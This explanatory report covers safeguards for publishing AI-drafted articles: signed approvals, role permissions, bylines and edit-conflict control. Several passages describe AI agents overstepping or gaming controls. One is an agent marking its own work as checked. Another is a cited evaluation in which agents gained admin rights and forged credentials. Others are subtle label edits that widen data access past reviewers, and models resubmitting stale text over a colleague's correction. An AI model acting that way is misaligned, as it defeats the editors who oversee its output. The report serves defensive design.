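Asking a language model to make the correction is riskier, because models often change more than they need to. For *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 short programs, each of which could be fixed by changing at most two lines. In one case, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both repairs passed the same tests. The researchers scored unnecessary change from 0 for none to nearly 1 for a complete rewrite. Asking models to keep as much of the original as possible lowered the average score from 0.195 to 0.131, which still left two-thirds of the excess.

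*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models on documents from 52 professional fields, including accounts and recipes. Each model made a complicated change and then reversed it, so a perfect model would have restored the original. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or damaged an average of 25% of the content. A conditional approval usually needs only one edit, so the results after the first two edits are more relevant. At that point, the same three models had preserved about 94% to 97% of the content. These tasks were much harder than correcting a figure, and AI companies have since released newer models, so the loss on a simple correction today is probably far smaller. But an unrequested change to 1% of a medical article could still be the change from 12% to 21%.

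One safeguard is to limit where the model can write. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a tool for AI-drafted papers that lets a model replace one block of at most 40 lines. The tool accepts the edit only if the paper still compiles and every citation and experimental number appears in an approved list or log. Otherwise, it restores the previous text.

Yang first tested the tool with scripted edits on 24 short manuscripts, each with eight different faults. Rewriting the whole section changed an unrelated "12 layers" to "16 layers" in all 192 cases, while the limited edit never did. The script introduced that error in every whole-section rewrite by design, so the result doesn't measure how often a model would make it. The test does show that a damaged paper can still compile.

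In the test with a live model, the tool accepted 75% of the model's proposed edits, and about 94% of those fixed the fault. About 6% of the accepted edits failed to preserve the unrelated line about the 12 layers, despite passing both checks. The model chooses which lines to replace, so it can include a line that nobody asked it to change. Checking numbers against a log also won't catch two genuine figures that have swapped places.

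A publisher that uses a model for corrections should compare the corrected text with the text the editor read and block any difference that isn't on the editor's list. PatchWrite falls back to rewriting the whole section when an edit fails, which may suit an early draft. If an edit fails after a conditional approval, the system should stop and ask the editor instead.

Many conditions that reviewers attach to an approval are too vague for a program to check reliably. If the condition is to "tone down the conclusion", a person has to read the new wording to judge whether it has been toned down by the right amount. The system should therefore treat such a comment as a rejection and return the revised text to the reviewer for a short second review.

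#### Publish and show the doubts

The publisher can also release the text as it stands and tell readers what the reviewer doubts. The research platform F1000Research does this routinely, because it publishes articles before peer review. Its *How It Works* lists three verdicts a reviewer can give: "Approved", "Approved with Reservations" and "Not Approved". The platform publishes the verdict with the article, along with the reviewer's name and full report.

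"Approved with Reservations" means that the reviewer sees academic merit in the article but wants several small changes or some larger ones. According to F1000Research's *How To Publish*, reviewers should make clear that those changes are necessary before they will give full approval, so the word "approved" somewhat overstates the reviewer's verdict.

Each version of an F1000Research article has its own permanent identifier and remains public. The recommended citation gives the version number and review verdicts in square brackets directly after the title, so that people don't accidentally drop them when copying. When a new version appears, F1000Research invites all the original reviewers to report on it, and they can change their verdicts. Reviewers may not submit a new report, so a publisher copying this system should show which version each reviewer read. Otherwise, an old verdict could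 seem to cover new text.

An article passes peer review with two full approvals, or with one full approval and two approvals with reservations. In the second case, PubMed and other research databases will list it even if the authors haven't made changes that two reviewers called necessary. This is defensible on a platform whose readers can see the reports and know that review is still going on. Newspaper readers don't expect a published article to still be under review, and they may see only a shared headline.

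Publishing a reviewer's doubts in a note beside the text works when the reviewer is unsure, for example about whether a small trial supports a broad conclusion. But an editor who writes "fine once the figure is corrected" already knows the figure is wrong, so it should be corrected before publication instead of published with a note.

### What a digital signature adds

The publication check relies on the approval record being genuine. In many systems that record is an entry in a database, so anyone who can write to the database can invent an approval. An account name isn't much better as proof. At MewDesign, automated programs post through a person's GitHub account, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that readers can't tell from the account name whether the person or a program wrote the text.

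A digital signature makes an approval much harder to forge. Software computes the signature from the approval record and the approver's private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create a new one. CHAP's verification puts the record into a standard form, then checks the signature against the key the approver was using at the time and confirms that nobody had cancelled that key. If an administrator changed the hash in a signed approval from revision 7's to revision 8's, the signature would become invalid.

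Shahid and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical dispute. A 15-person creative agency uses AI to draft an advertising campaign, and the client approves it. Six months later, the client's new marketing chief complains that the tagline isn't the one the client accepted. The agency has a chat thread, comments in a design tool, an email with a version attached, and a reply reading "looks great let's go". The person who sent that reply has left the client's company, and nobody can establish which version the client approved.

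Under CHAP, the client would have signed a record containing the approver's identity, the time and the content hash of the final version. The agency could verify the signature and compare the hash in the record with the hash of the campaign it ran. If they matched, the new marketing chief couldn't plausibly deny that the company had approved the tagline.

The signature on the approval covers the approval record, which contains a hash of the campaign file. If the file changes, the signature remains valid, but the file no longer matches the hash. Shahid and colleagues are therefore not quite right that any change to the file would invalidate the signature. Software has to verify the signature and also check the file against the hash. The agency must keep the approved file too.

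A signature stops the agency from attaching the client's approval to a later version, and an editor who rejected an article can keep a signed copy of the rejection in case the publisher deletes the original. But a signature proves only that someone used the key. An AI agent that controls the browser session where the key is available may be able to sign as the editor. CHAP lets a system require a fresh login before important decisions, which makes this harder.

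CHAP is still a draft (version 0.2), and its client dispute is an illustration, not a report from a real agency. Shahid and colleagues also say the protocol cannot solve the problem of a person who approves without reading.

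## Who may write, approve and publish

A valid signature shows that someone used the health editor's key, but the health editor may be the wrong person to approve the article, for example because they wrote half of it. Before software can check anyone's right to approve, the organisation has to list what each member of staff may do, and what the AI that drafts its articles may do.

### Roles and actions

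A newsroom could divide the work like this.

| Role | Draft | Edit | Evaluate | Approve | Publish | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI author | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Can ask |
| Human author | Yes | Yes | Not their own text | Not their own text | No | Can ask |
| Reviewer | No | Can suggest changes | Yes | Only the parts assigned to them | No | Can ask |
| Editor | Yes | Yes | Not their own text | The whole package, unless they changed it | No | Yes |
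| Publishing service | No | No | No | No | Only with a valid approval record | On an editor's order |

Only the publishing service can publish. Senior editors do not have a button that puts an article straight on the website, because it would skip the publication check and people would mostly use it when they were in a hurry.

The AI author may not evaluate its own drafts, and some systems enforce this only through an explicit setting. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, any person or program with write permission can report that a required check has passed, unless the owner names the one program whose reports count. An agent that saves drafts has write permission, so without that setting it could mark its own work as checked. A publisher needs to restrict who can write evaluation records in the same way.

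Withdrawing an article should be easier than publishing it. Taking down a correct article for an hour does little harm, while a false figure about a medical treatment does more harm the longer it stays up. A single editor can therefore order a withdrawal, but putting the article back should take a new approval. The AI can only request a withdrawal, because if it could remove articles itself, it could also remove accurate ones.

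Even a very small publisher can set this up. Subarashi's *Access & provenance* lists the permissions on a small personal site where Anthropic's model Claude works as an editor with its own access token. Claude reviews drafts and can propose small fixes to published posts. The reviewer role can comment but not write, and only the site's owner can change the live version directly. The list also marks which limits GitHub enforces and which are only conventions. Every publisher should know the difference, since a program with the necessary access can break a convention.

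### Keeping the drafting system away from publication

Many publishing functions authorize a request by checking which account made it, so an AI that drafts through an account with publishing rights can also publish.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, propose that the publishing function should require an approval record as its credential instead of the caller's identity. As in UT Austin's design, the record covers one exact draft, works once and soon expires. The drafting agent has no connection to the publishing function and no approval record. If someone connects the agent by mistake, it still has no credential, and if it obtains a record, it can publish only the draft that a person has already approved.

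Lee and Lee, of Korea Trade Network, write about data sharing between companies. In a "dataspace", companies exchange records such as customs papers under policies that software enforces. A policy sets who may see which fields and can attach duties, such as hiding the buyer's name. AI agents request the data and may also draft the policies, so an agent that could publish a policy would be writing the rules for agents like itself.

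They hold that an agent may draft a policy but not make it binding. They define a policy's author as whoever makes it binding, regardless of who wrote the words. By that definition, the author of an AI-drafted article is the person who authorised its publication, which is roughly how newsrooms already assign blame.

They prove that an agent acting alone can't change the published policies, or gain a right that those policies didn't grant, if four conditions hold:

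- Publishing is not among the actions the agent can take.
- The publishing function requires an approval record from the approval service.
- No sequence of the agent's actions can produce such a record.
- Every data-sharing agreement uses the policy that the provider has stored at that moment, so the agent can't negotiate different terms.

The proof follows almost immediately from the conditions, and Lee and Lee call the proposition shallow by design. Making the conditions true is harder. Lee and Lee tested only the fourth condition, in 12 negotiations between working copies of data-sharing software. When the requesting side asked for wider terms, the provider's software returned the stored policy, and all three agreements that went through matched it. But after the provider had widened a policy, a request that quoted the old offer received the new one. A website set to publish the latest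 revision likewise substitutes the new version for the old one.

The third condition, that no agent can reach the approval service or obtain its keys, is probably the easiest to get wrong. Lee and Lee describe an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 in which AI agents gained administrator rights on a server and later forged administrator credentials. A publisher should therefore keep its approval service on a system that the drafting AI can't connect to. The list of approvers needs the same protection, because an AI that can add a name to it doesn't need to forge anything.

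### How an AI still influences what people approve

Lee and Lee concede that their proposition covers only the smaller part of the problem. An agent that can't publish can still write the text that an honest person approves. If drafts arrive faster than people can read them, approval becomes a formality, and whoever writes the drafts in effect decides what gets published.

To find out how much a draft could change, they wrote a policy for a certificate of origin, a trade document that records where goods were made. They made 90 separate edits to the policy and its supporting labels and tested each against 344,512 possible requests for data. With no filter, 75 of the 90 edits changed who could see something or weakened a duty. The other 15 had no effect.

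Six of the 75 reclassified a field without changing the policy's wording. The policy required software to hide any field labelled as an identity, including the name of the consignee, who receives the goods. Relabelling the consignee as a public trade fact let through 80 requests that the software had previously refused. The duty to hide identities now covered two fields instead of three, but the change would look like a minor label correction to the person approving it.

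Lee and Lee compared automatic filters that pick out risky edits and send them to two human reviewers. One filter used only the policy text, and another also used the labels. Lee and Lee applied the rules first narrowly, so that deleting a duty counted as risky but limiting its scope did not, and then broadly, so that any loosening counted.

| Filter | Text edits with an effect that passed (of 69) | Reclassifications that passed (of 6) | Edits without effect that it flagged (of 15) |
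|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 6 | 0 |
| Policy text, narrow rules | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Policy text, broad rules | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Text and labels, broad rules | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The filter that read only the policy passed all six reclassifications under both sets of rules because the policy text hadn't changed. The fix was to flag every reclassification, which makes more work for reviewers.

A publisher's labels can determine who has to approve an article. Suppose a newsroom requires the health editor's approval for anything filed under "health", and the AI author chooses the category. If it files an article about a medical trial under "lifestyle", the health editor won't be asked to approve it, even though the text is the same. The AI can suggest a category, but a person should confirm any label that has this effect.

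These results show that such edits are possible but not that they are common. Lee and Lee made the edits themselves, and one of them wrote the edit generator, the filters and the program that scored them. They also counted an edit as handled once the filter sent it to a person, and didn't measure whether that person would notice anything wrong. The central register meant to hold the labels does not exist yet.

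Systems in this area often lack an approval step. Lee and Lee examined four systems in which language models write policies or data models, and none had a person or a rule to determine whether the output could go into use. The developers had measured only the output's quality.

### When a reviewer becomes an author

Suppose the health editor approves revision 7 of the trial article, then notices a clumsy sentence and changes "may reduce relapses" to "reduces relapses", which creates revision 8. Nobody else has read the new claim. If the editor can also approve revision 8, one person will have both written and approved a medical claim, and the record will still show the article as properly approved.

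GitHub's "require approval of the most recent push" rule covers this situation. When it is on, someone other than the person who made the latest push (an upload of changes) must approve it before the work can join the protected version. Houwing's *What's GitHub's new require approval of the most recent push policy* says GitHub added the rule in October 2022 to stop people from adding changes during a review and then approving them themselves or relying on a colleague's earlier approval. Even a reviewer who applies their own suggested fix needs someone else to approve it. Under this rule, the health editor's approval of revision 8 of the trial article wouldn't count, and a second editor would have to read "reduces relapses".

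The rule bars only the person who uploaded the latest version from approving it, so people can sometimes approve their own work. Say the health editor rewrites a paragraph and the reporter then fixes a comma. The health editor can now approve the whole text, including their own paragraph, because the reporter changed it last. A publisher can prevent this by barring anyone who has changed the text since the last independent approval from approving it.

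GitHub calls the rule a compromise because earlier approvals stay in place after a change. It recommends cancelling those approvals if people are worried about unapproved material entering approved work. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* requires both protections for the agency's own code.

Any other program that can release the work must also apply the rule. Mergify's *Merge protections honor GitHub's "require approval of most recent push"* (2026) announced that its tool for merging code now adds a matching condition automatically. By default, GitHub exempts administrators from these protections, though they may well be the people working late to meet a deadline.

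AI agents make it harder to tell whether a reviewer is someone other than the author. If an agent uploads its draft through the reporter's account, GitHub treats the reporter as its author and doesn't let them approve it. If the agent has its own account, the reporter counts as an independent reviewer, even if they chose the angle and sources and wrote the instructions. For a medical claim, treating the reporter as an author in both cases would be safer.

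A newsroom with one editor on the night shift can't always find a second person to approve a change. CHAP's "override" allows self-approval, which seems fine for correcting a misspelt name. A changed figure or conclusion should wait for someone else's approval, or the article can go out without it.

### Registered keys for AI authors

If several AI systems write for a publisher, the publisher needs to know which one wrote what. If one is found to invent quotations, for instance, the publisher will want a list of everything that system has written. A digital signature that matches the author's registered key is much better evidence of authorship than a name in a text field, which any program can fill in.

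On The Machine Herald, an experimental news site, each AI author, or "contributor bot", uses such a key to sign its article and list of sources. Software checks the submission, and then the "Chief Editor", which is also an AI, decides whether to publish. The site keeps a record of every decision and says that no human can publish to it directly, so articles appear without human approval.

Before version 3.7.0, released on 17 April 2026, the Machine Herald's system checked only that submissions had the right structure and did not verify their signatures, according to *Pipeline*, the site's log of software changes. An audit then found 247 earlier submissions whose signatures didn't match the registered key of the bot named as author. A change of format accounted for 40 of them. The other 207 had placeholders instead of signatures, which the software had written when a bot's private key was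 unavailable.

The operators left those articles online as a historical record and published a command that lists them, which is more open than most sites are. Since version 3.7.0, the software has refused to create a submission if a key is missing, and the Chief Editor treats an unregistered bot as an error instead of a warning. Any publisher could make the same mistake, because a page of signatures looks the same whether or not anything checks them. A publisher can test its system by submitting a draft with a bad signature and seeing whether it is rejected.

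### Permission to use a person's name

A false byline is harder to catch with a key, since the person named may have had nothing to do with the article. In September 2026, Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter at Cleveland's Plain Dealer, found her byline on a Cleveland.com story published while she was on her honeymoon. Tobitt reports that Durbin said she had not written or reviewed any of it, and that it didn't draw on her past reporting. The site removed her name and said in a note that the byline was an error. The story is now credited to the "Express Desk", which uses AI tools to help produce content that staff review and edit.

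According to the journalism magazine CJR, the newsroom's AI-assisted stories carry only the reporter's byline, unless the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release. In that case the reporter shares the byline with the Express Desk. The editor, Chris Quinn, compares AI to Excel, which nobody thinks of crediting.

The editor's approval of the package would not have protected Durbin, because it shows only that the editor accepted the use of her name, not that she did. The publisher also needs a record that the named person agreed to a particular form of credit on a particular revision. The editor can approve two versions of the package in advance, one with the reporter's name and one with a desk byline. If there is no record of the reporter's permission, the publishing service uses the second version, so publication doesn't have to wait for a reporter who is away.

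#### The dispute at McClatchy

McClatchy, which owns 30 American newspapers, has had a much larger dispute over bylines. In early 2026 it introduced a "content scaling agent", a tool built on Claude that turns reporters' published stories into summaries, explainers, video scripts and versions for particular audiences. TheWrap's *'More Stories, More Inventory'* found that the credits on these pieces varied from paper to paper.

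| Newspaper | Credit on the AI-produced version | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Centre Daily Times | "Reporting by" the reporter, "produced with AI assistance" | No union at the time |
| Miami Herald | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter | The union contract covers the use of bylines |
| Sacramento Bee | "Edited by" a senior editor, "produced with AI assistance" | Reporters used a contract right to withhold their names |
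| Wichita Eagle, News & Observer | The reporter's ordinary byline | Reporters chose it after reworking the drafts, according to a McClatchy executive |

McClatchy did not answer reporters' questions, but its executives had explained their position at a staff meeting on 17 March. Kathy Vetter, chief of staff for local news, said that the company owns the reporters' work and has every right to reuse it. If a contract lets reporters remove their names, an editor could put their own name on the new version; otherwise, the company would use the reporter's name. Vetter also argued that a label such as "AI-produced" plays down the reporting behind a story, since the tool only reformats it. Eric Nelson, the vice president of local news, said that reporters' names show "authority" to Google and help the articles rank higher in search results.

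The reporters objected because they hadn't written these articles. Ariane Lange of the Sacramento Bee said in The Spokesman-Review's *Reporters at McClatchy withhold bylines in dispute over AI content* that signing them "feels like a lie", even when the articles drew on a reporter's work. At the Bee, 31 of the union's 35 members signed a letter withholding their names. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reports that the Bee's executive editor, Chris Fusco, then confirmed that the paper would not add their names.

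Vetter is probably right that the company may reuse the text, and a summary that didn't mention the reporter would hide where the facts came from. But owning an article doesn't make its reporter the writer of the new version. The Miami Herald's wording comes closest to solving this, because it credits the reporter with the original work and the AI with the rewriting, though a reader who finds a mistake in the summary will probably still blame the only person it names. More than 65 staff at the Herald and its sister paper in Bradenton told management that their contract forbids any use of their bylines without consent.

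Setty (2026) reported that McClatchy's journalists were assured the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". Even if that were always true, a summary could still mislead by leaving something out. If a story about a small trial is reduced to five bullet points that omit the trial's size, the reporter has good reason to refuse the byline.

The byline strike largely worked where reporters had a union. By October, managers in many newsrooms had honoured it and used editors' names instead, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Using editors' names solves the problem only if the editors have read the articles and agreed to take responsibility for them, but in September McClatchy laid off three of the four editors at the Idaho Statesman.

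Reporters at the Centre Daily Times had no such protection. The paper first used a generic AI byline, then switched to reporters' names in February, according to Straight Arrow's *A major newspaper chain is pivoting to AI-created articles* (2026). In May, all seven of its reporters asked the company to recognise a union, and one of their priorities was control over their bylines.

A generic byline can mislead readers as much as a borrowed name. Tobitt also describes Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites that published AI-generated articles under invented journalists' names until May 2026. It now uses bylines such as "VegOut Editorial Team" and says that human editors approve everything. The technology magazine Futurism found team bylines on pieces that still seemed to be fully AI-generated, including personal essays. A team byline should therefore be linked to an approval record that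 names a real person, even if readers see only the team name.

#### AI text beside a reporter's own story

Reporters can also object to a publisher's use of AI when they wrote the whole article themselves. On 28 October 2026, journalists at the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier in Ohio began withholding their bylines for 14 days from stories that featured DeeperDive, a chatbot that summarises the papers' coverage. Their union's account, *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (NewsGuild, 2026), says that the summaries appear without the human check required by the policy of the papers' owner, USA TODAY Co. The union says that in one case that month, DeeperDive replaced a murder suspect's name with that of the reporter covering the case.

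The reporter had agreed to put their name on a story, and the company later placed an AI-generated version of the news beside it. A permission that covered only the story's text would still be valid, because the text hadn't changed. The permission should cover the whole package, including the list of parts that the publisher can't keep from changing. A reporter who saw "AI chatbot" on that list could then refuse before publication.

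## Reserving work and handling simultaneous edits

A newsroom can lose work when two authors edit the same article at the same time, even if both are authorised. Suppose a reporter and an AI author both load revision 7 of the trial article at 9:00. The reporter corrects the number of patients from 400 to 40 and saves revision 8 at 9:10. The AI author, still working from its copy of revision 7, adds a paragraph about side effects and saves revision 9 at 9:15. The software stores the whole text it receives, so the number in revision 9 is 400 again.

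Programmers call this a **lost update**. The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, describes it as one program accidentally overwriting what another did in parallel. Neither author gets a warning, and the reporter has little reason to recheck a figure they have just corrected.

Software can prevent lost updates with a reservation, which lets only one author work at a time, or with a concurrency check, which lets authors work simultaneously but refuses any save based on an outdated revision.

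### Reservations

A reservation is a time-limited claim on a document or topic, which programmers usually call a lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed using leases to keep copies of files consistent across a network. An ordinary lock can block an article indefinitely if its holder crashes, but a lease expires. Gray and Cheriton found that short leases limit the harm from a crash and still perform well.

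For the trial article, the reservation would name the AI author as holder and expire at, say, 9:10. If the AI needs longer, the program running it renews the reservation before then. If that program crashes before renewing it, the reporter can take over at 9:10.

It is hard to decide how long an AI author's reservation should last, because a model can take minutes to write a passage. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a system for sharing documents among AI agents that gives each writer 30 seconds by default. Its developer had not foreseen that the timer could run out while the model was still writing, causing a good edit to be thrown away. The developer does not yet have a formula for setting the limit. A short reservation with frequent renewals is probably the best compromise, but it also needs a maximum total length, since a program can keep renewing for a model that is stuck.

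Reservations can also cover topics. If two AI authors pick up the same press release, they will write two articles about one trial. A concurrency check won't detect the duplication, because each author is saving to a different document. A reservation on the trial's registration number would stop the second article before it was written.

*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) recommends asking what happens if a lock fails. If the reservation on a topic fails, the newsroom pays for an extra draft. But when a reservation is the only protection against lost updates, its failure can put the wrong number of patients in a medical article, so it needs much more care.

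### When an expired holder saves anyway

When a reservation expires, the reservation service can give the article to someone else. Expiry doesn't stop the previous holder, which may still be running and may not have detected that its reservation ended. The fix is to give each new reservation a higher number, called a fencing token, and to require that number with each save. This timeline uses the numbers from Kleppmann's example.

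| Time | Event | If the store ignores the numbers | If the store checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | AI author reserves the article until 9:10 (number 33) and loads revision 7 | | |
| 9:04 | The AI author's server freezes | | |
| 9:10 | The reservation expires | | |
| 9:11 | Reporter reserves the article (number 34) and loads revision 7 | | |
| 9:15 | Reporter saves the corrected figure | Becomes revision 8 | Becomes revision 8, and the store remembers 34 |
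| 9:20 | The server recovers and submits the AI's draft | Becomes revision 9, without the correction | Refused, because 33 is lower than 34 |

Having the AI author check the clock just before it saves would not solve this, because its server can freeze between the check and the save, or the network can delay the message. Kleppmann cites a GitHub incident in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds, and notes that the database HBase used to have the expired-holder bug.

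Kleppmann's rule still leaves a gap. If the AI author's server recovers at 9:13, the reporter holds reservation 34 but hasn't saved anything, so the highest number the store has received is 33. The store accepts the AI's draft, and the reporter's save at 9:15 then erases it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets a stricter rule that only the current holder may write. To enforce this, the store would have to refuse 33 as soon as the reservation service had issued 34, so the service has to notify the store of each new reservation.

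Fencing tokens protect the text only if the program that stores it checks them. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that issues these tokens but doesn't check them on ordinary storage writes. The coding agents in *Before the Pull Request* (2026) can ignore one another's reservations, though the log would record it, and Pang and colleagues admit that their own reservations leave a race condition. Etcd, a data store often used for coordination, has two small programs that reproduce the error and the fix, which a team can run before building its own system.

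### Naming the revision in every save

With a concurrency check, nobody has to reserve work. Each save includes the number of the revision its author started from, and the store rejects the save if that revision is no longer current. In the opening example, the AI author would submit its new paragraph at 9:15 as a change to revision 7. The store would reject the change because revision 8 was now current, and the reporter's correction would survive.

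Kung and Robinson proposed the method in 1981, in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, as an alternative to locking in databases. They called it "optimistic" because the system goes ahead as if no conflict will occur, and backs out if one does. According to *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control (1981)*, a later summary of their paper, each piece of work has phases for reading, checking and writing.

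In a database, a program can put the check into the instruction that saves the text:

```
UPDATE articles
SET body = 'the new text', revision = 8
WHERE id = 123 AND revision = 7
```

If revision 7 is still current, the database changes one row. If someone else has already saved revision 8, no row matches, so the database changes nothing. It doesn't treat this as an error, so the program has to check how many rows changed. Otherwise the program may tell the author that the draft was saved when it was lost.

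Websites have a standard way to do the same thing. When a program loads an article, the server sends a label for that version, called an ETag. The program returns the label when it saves:

```
PUT /articles/123
If-Match: "revision-7"
```

The label can be a revision number or a content hash. If it no longer matches, the server refuses the save and returns error 412, "Precondition Failed". *HTTP Semantics*, edited by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), contains the current rules for these conditional requests. It replaced the IETF's *RFC 7232*, which previously covered them, among other standards.

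A program can normally leave out the condition and overwrite whatever is there. *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026) proposes that servers refuse requests without the condition, returning error 428, "Precondition Required". The proposal is one person's draft, not a standard, but publishers can already refuse these requests on their own servers.

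#### Work that depends on other files

If a save names only the article revision it was based on, the check misses changes to anything else the edit relies on. An AI author might read a data table and write "a 12% cut" while a colleague corrects the table to 9%. The save still succeeds with the outdated figure because nobody has changed the article.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with STORM, a system for AI agents that write code together. STORM records the version of every file an agent reads and accepts the agent's save only if none of those files has changed since. In the trial article, a change to the data table would block the new sentence until the AI author had read the corrected figure.

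Some programs read an article but never save to it, so a check at save time misses them. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports tests in which one agent wrote a support ticket and another read it and passed on a decision. In three of 100 sessions, the reader acted on the first version of the ticket before the writer changed it. The system checked only agents that wrote something, so it let the outdated decisions through. A program that turns articles into phone alerts could make the same mistake. The program should state which revision it read, and the alert service should check that this revision is still current before sending the alert.

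### Why the check and the save must be one step

If a program checked the current revision and saved in a separate step, it would leave the same gap between check and use that let the wrong figure through at 10:06. The condition inside the database instruction closes the gap because the database blocks other changes while it compares and writes.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared a separate check before the write with a version check inside the write. They used a working database and operations such as restarting a job or publishing a catalogue entry. In one test, they deliberately introduced a change between the check and the write. Unsafe writes occurred in 45.5% of attempts with a separate check, the same share as with no check, and in none with the version check inside the write.

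When other programs wrote at random moments instead, the separate check failed on at most 0.2% of attempts. A newsroom could test such a system for a week without seeing a problem and still lose a correction months later.

The revision number also has to come from the software's record of what the AI loaded, because a model may output the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 actions that three small models had proposed. When the check used the model's number, 4.9% of the decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when it used the software's record. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave a number other than the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals. If a model is shown revision 7 but outputs "8", and a colleague has just saved revision 8, the check passes and the AI's edit overwrites the colleague's work. Some of the other models copied the number correctly almost every time,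 but there is no reason to rely on that when the software already has the number on record.

Every way of changing the article needs the same check. Jurkovikj's list of these includes background programs, scheduled jobs and administrators' tools, any of which could overwrite an article that the editing page protects. If a server accepts a save but carries it out later, it has to either check again at that point or reserve the revision until then.

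### How often an edit overtakes a review

A reviewer is in much the same position as the second author, since the draft can change while they read. If edits arrive independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one during a review of t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

To see why, we can divide the review into n very short slices. The chance of an edit in any one slice is about λt/n, so the chance of no edits in the whole review is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt), so the chance that the review is out of date when it ends is 1 − e^(−λt).

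| Edits per hour | 5-minute review | 15-minute review | 30-minute review | 60-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| 2 | 15% | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 57% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With two edits an hour, the chance that an edit arrives during a review is about 63% for a 30-minute review and 15% for a 5-minute one. If the reviewer starts again whenever this happens, they need e^(λt) readings on average, where λ is the rate of edits and t is the length of a review. For the 30-minute review, that is about 2.7 readings, or 82 minutes of work. With ten edits an hour, which a few AI programs could easily produce, it is about 148 readings, so in practice nobody would finish.

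Real edits often come in bursts. An AI author may make a dozen changes in a minute and then none for an hour. This makes a review at a random time safer than the formula implies. But reviews tend to begin just after someone has finished a draft, when colleagues and copy-editing programs are still correcting it, so the formula may well underestimate the risk for those reviews.

For anything longer than a quick look, the system should therefore freeze the draft while the reviewer reads it. At two edits an hour, freezing an article for 30 minutes delays one edit on average, which is better than having the reviewer read it 2.7 times. Other authors can still write suggestions, which the system can queue until the reviewer has decided. The freeze has to apply to automatic programs as well as people. Like any other reservation, it needs a time limit, and an editor must be able to break it if someone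 discovers that the draft is dangerously wrong.

Giving each section of a long report its own hash also lets the reviewer reread only the sections that changed, just as separate file hashes let automated checks skip unchanged files.

### What to do with a stale submission

When an author submits a draft based on an old revision, the system can reject it, return it with the differences shown, or merge it with the current text.

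#### Reject it

Rejecting a conflicting edit outright is the simplest response and never creates a text that nobody wrote, but it can waste a lot of work. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran groups of AI agents on ten tasks in which their work collided. When a conflict forced an agent to start over, the group took longer than agents working one after another and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and customers pay for.

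Locks were hardly better, making the group only 1.04 times as fast as taking turns. This was partly because agents often deadlocked, each waiting for something another held. With no coordination, the agents were fast but only 13% of the trials succeeded. For work that collides this much, a newsroom might as well let its AI authors take turns. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* recommends locking before reading when wasted AI work is worse than a missed chance to collaborate, because an agent that can't get the lock stops before the model has written anything.

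The version check also blocks harmless changes, 80% of them in Zheng and colleagues' scripted tests. A narrower check, which covered only the facts each operation depended on, blocked no harmless changes but let through all five dangers that nobody had listed in advance. Nobody can list every fact that a paragraph of prose depends on, so the version check is safer for articles. The publisher should keep it and make rejections easy to recover from.

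#### Return it with the differences

Wikipedia has handled simultaneous edits for years, because anyone can edit most of its pages at any time. Its software merges two edits if they touch different parts of a page and shows the second editor a conflict screen if they overlap. According to *How often are new editors involved in edit conflicts*, a page on Wikimedia's developer task tracker, Phabricator, Wikimedia's sites logged between 1,605 and 1,951 conflicts a day in the first half of February 2018. Another log had caught fewer than a tenth of them, apparently because it dropped records with more than about 1,000 characters of text.

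A two-column version of the conflict screen, also described on Wikimedia Phabricator, shows the editor's changes and those in the saved page on one side, with differences highlighted and unchanged text greyed out. The other side has an editing box, and the site publishes only what is in that box. The editor has to assemble the final text and can read all of it before saving.

The same approach can work for AI authors. When STORM refuses a save, it returns the current text, the changes since the agent last read the file, and a list of other files that have changed. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

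Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 software projects, with four agents writing code under a manager. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM's agents passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests. Agents that worked on separate copies and merged them afterwards passed 63.8%, and a single agent passed 66.4%. STORM also beat separate copies with each of the two other models, but on this measure the single agent did slightly better than STORM. The results are good evidence for catching conflicts early, but weaker evidence for putting several AI authors on one document.

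The wording of the refusal matters a lot. Zheng and colleagues studied what small models did after the system blocked an action that was no longer safe.

| What the system told the model | Share of cases in which it tried again anyway |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A required condition has failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
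| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

An AI author that sees only "error 412" may fetch the new label, attach it to its old text and resubmit. The save would then succeed and erase the reporter's correction. Jurkovikj's draft forbids this and requires the program to look at the current text first. The error message could show that the reporter changed the number of patients from 400 to 40 at 9:10, and the system should refuse a resubmission that changes the number back without a reason.

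#### Merge it automatically

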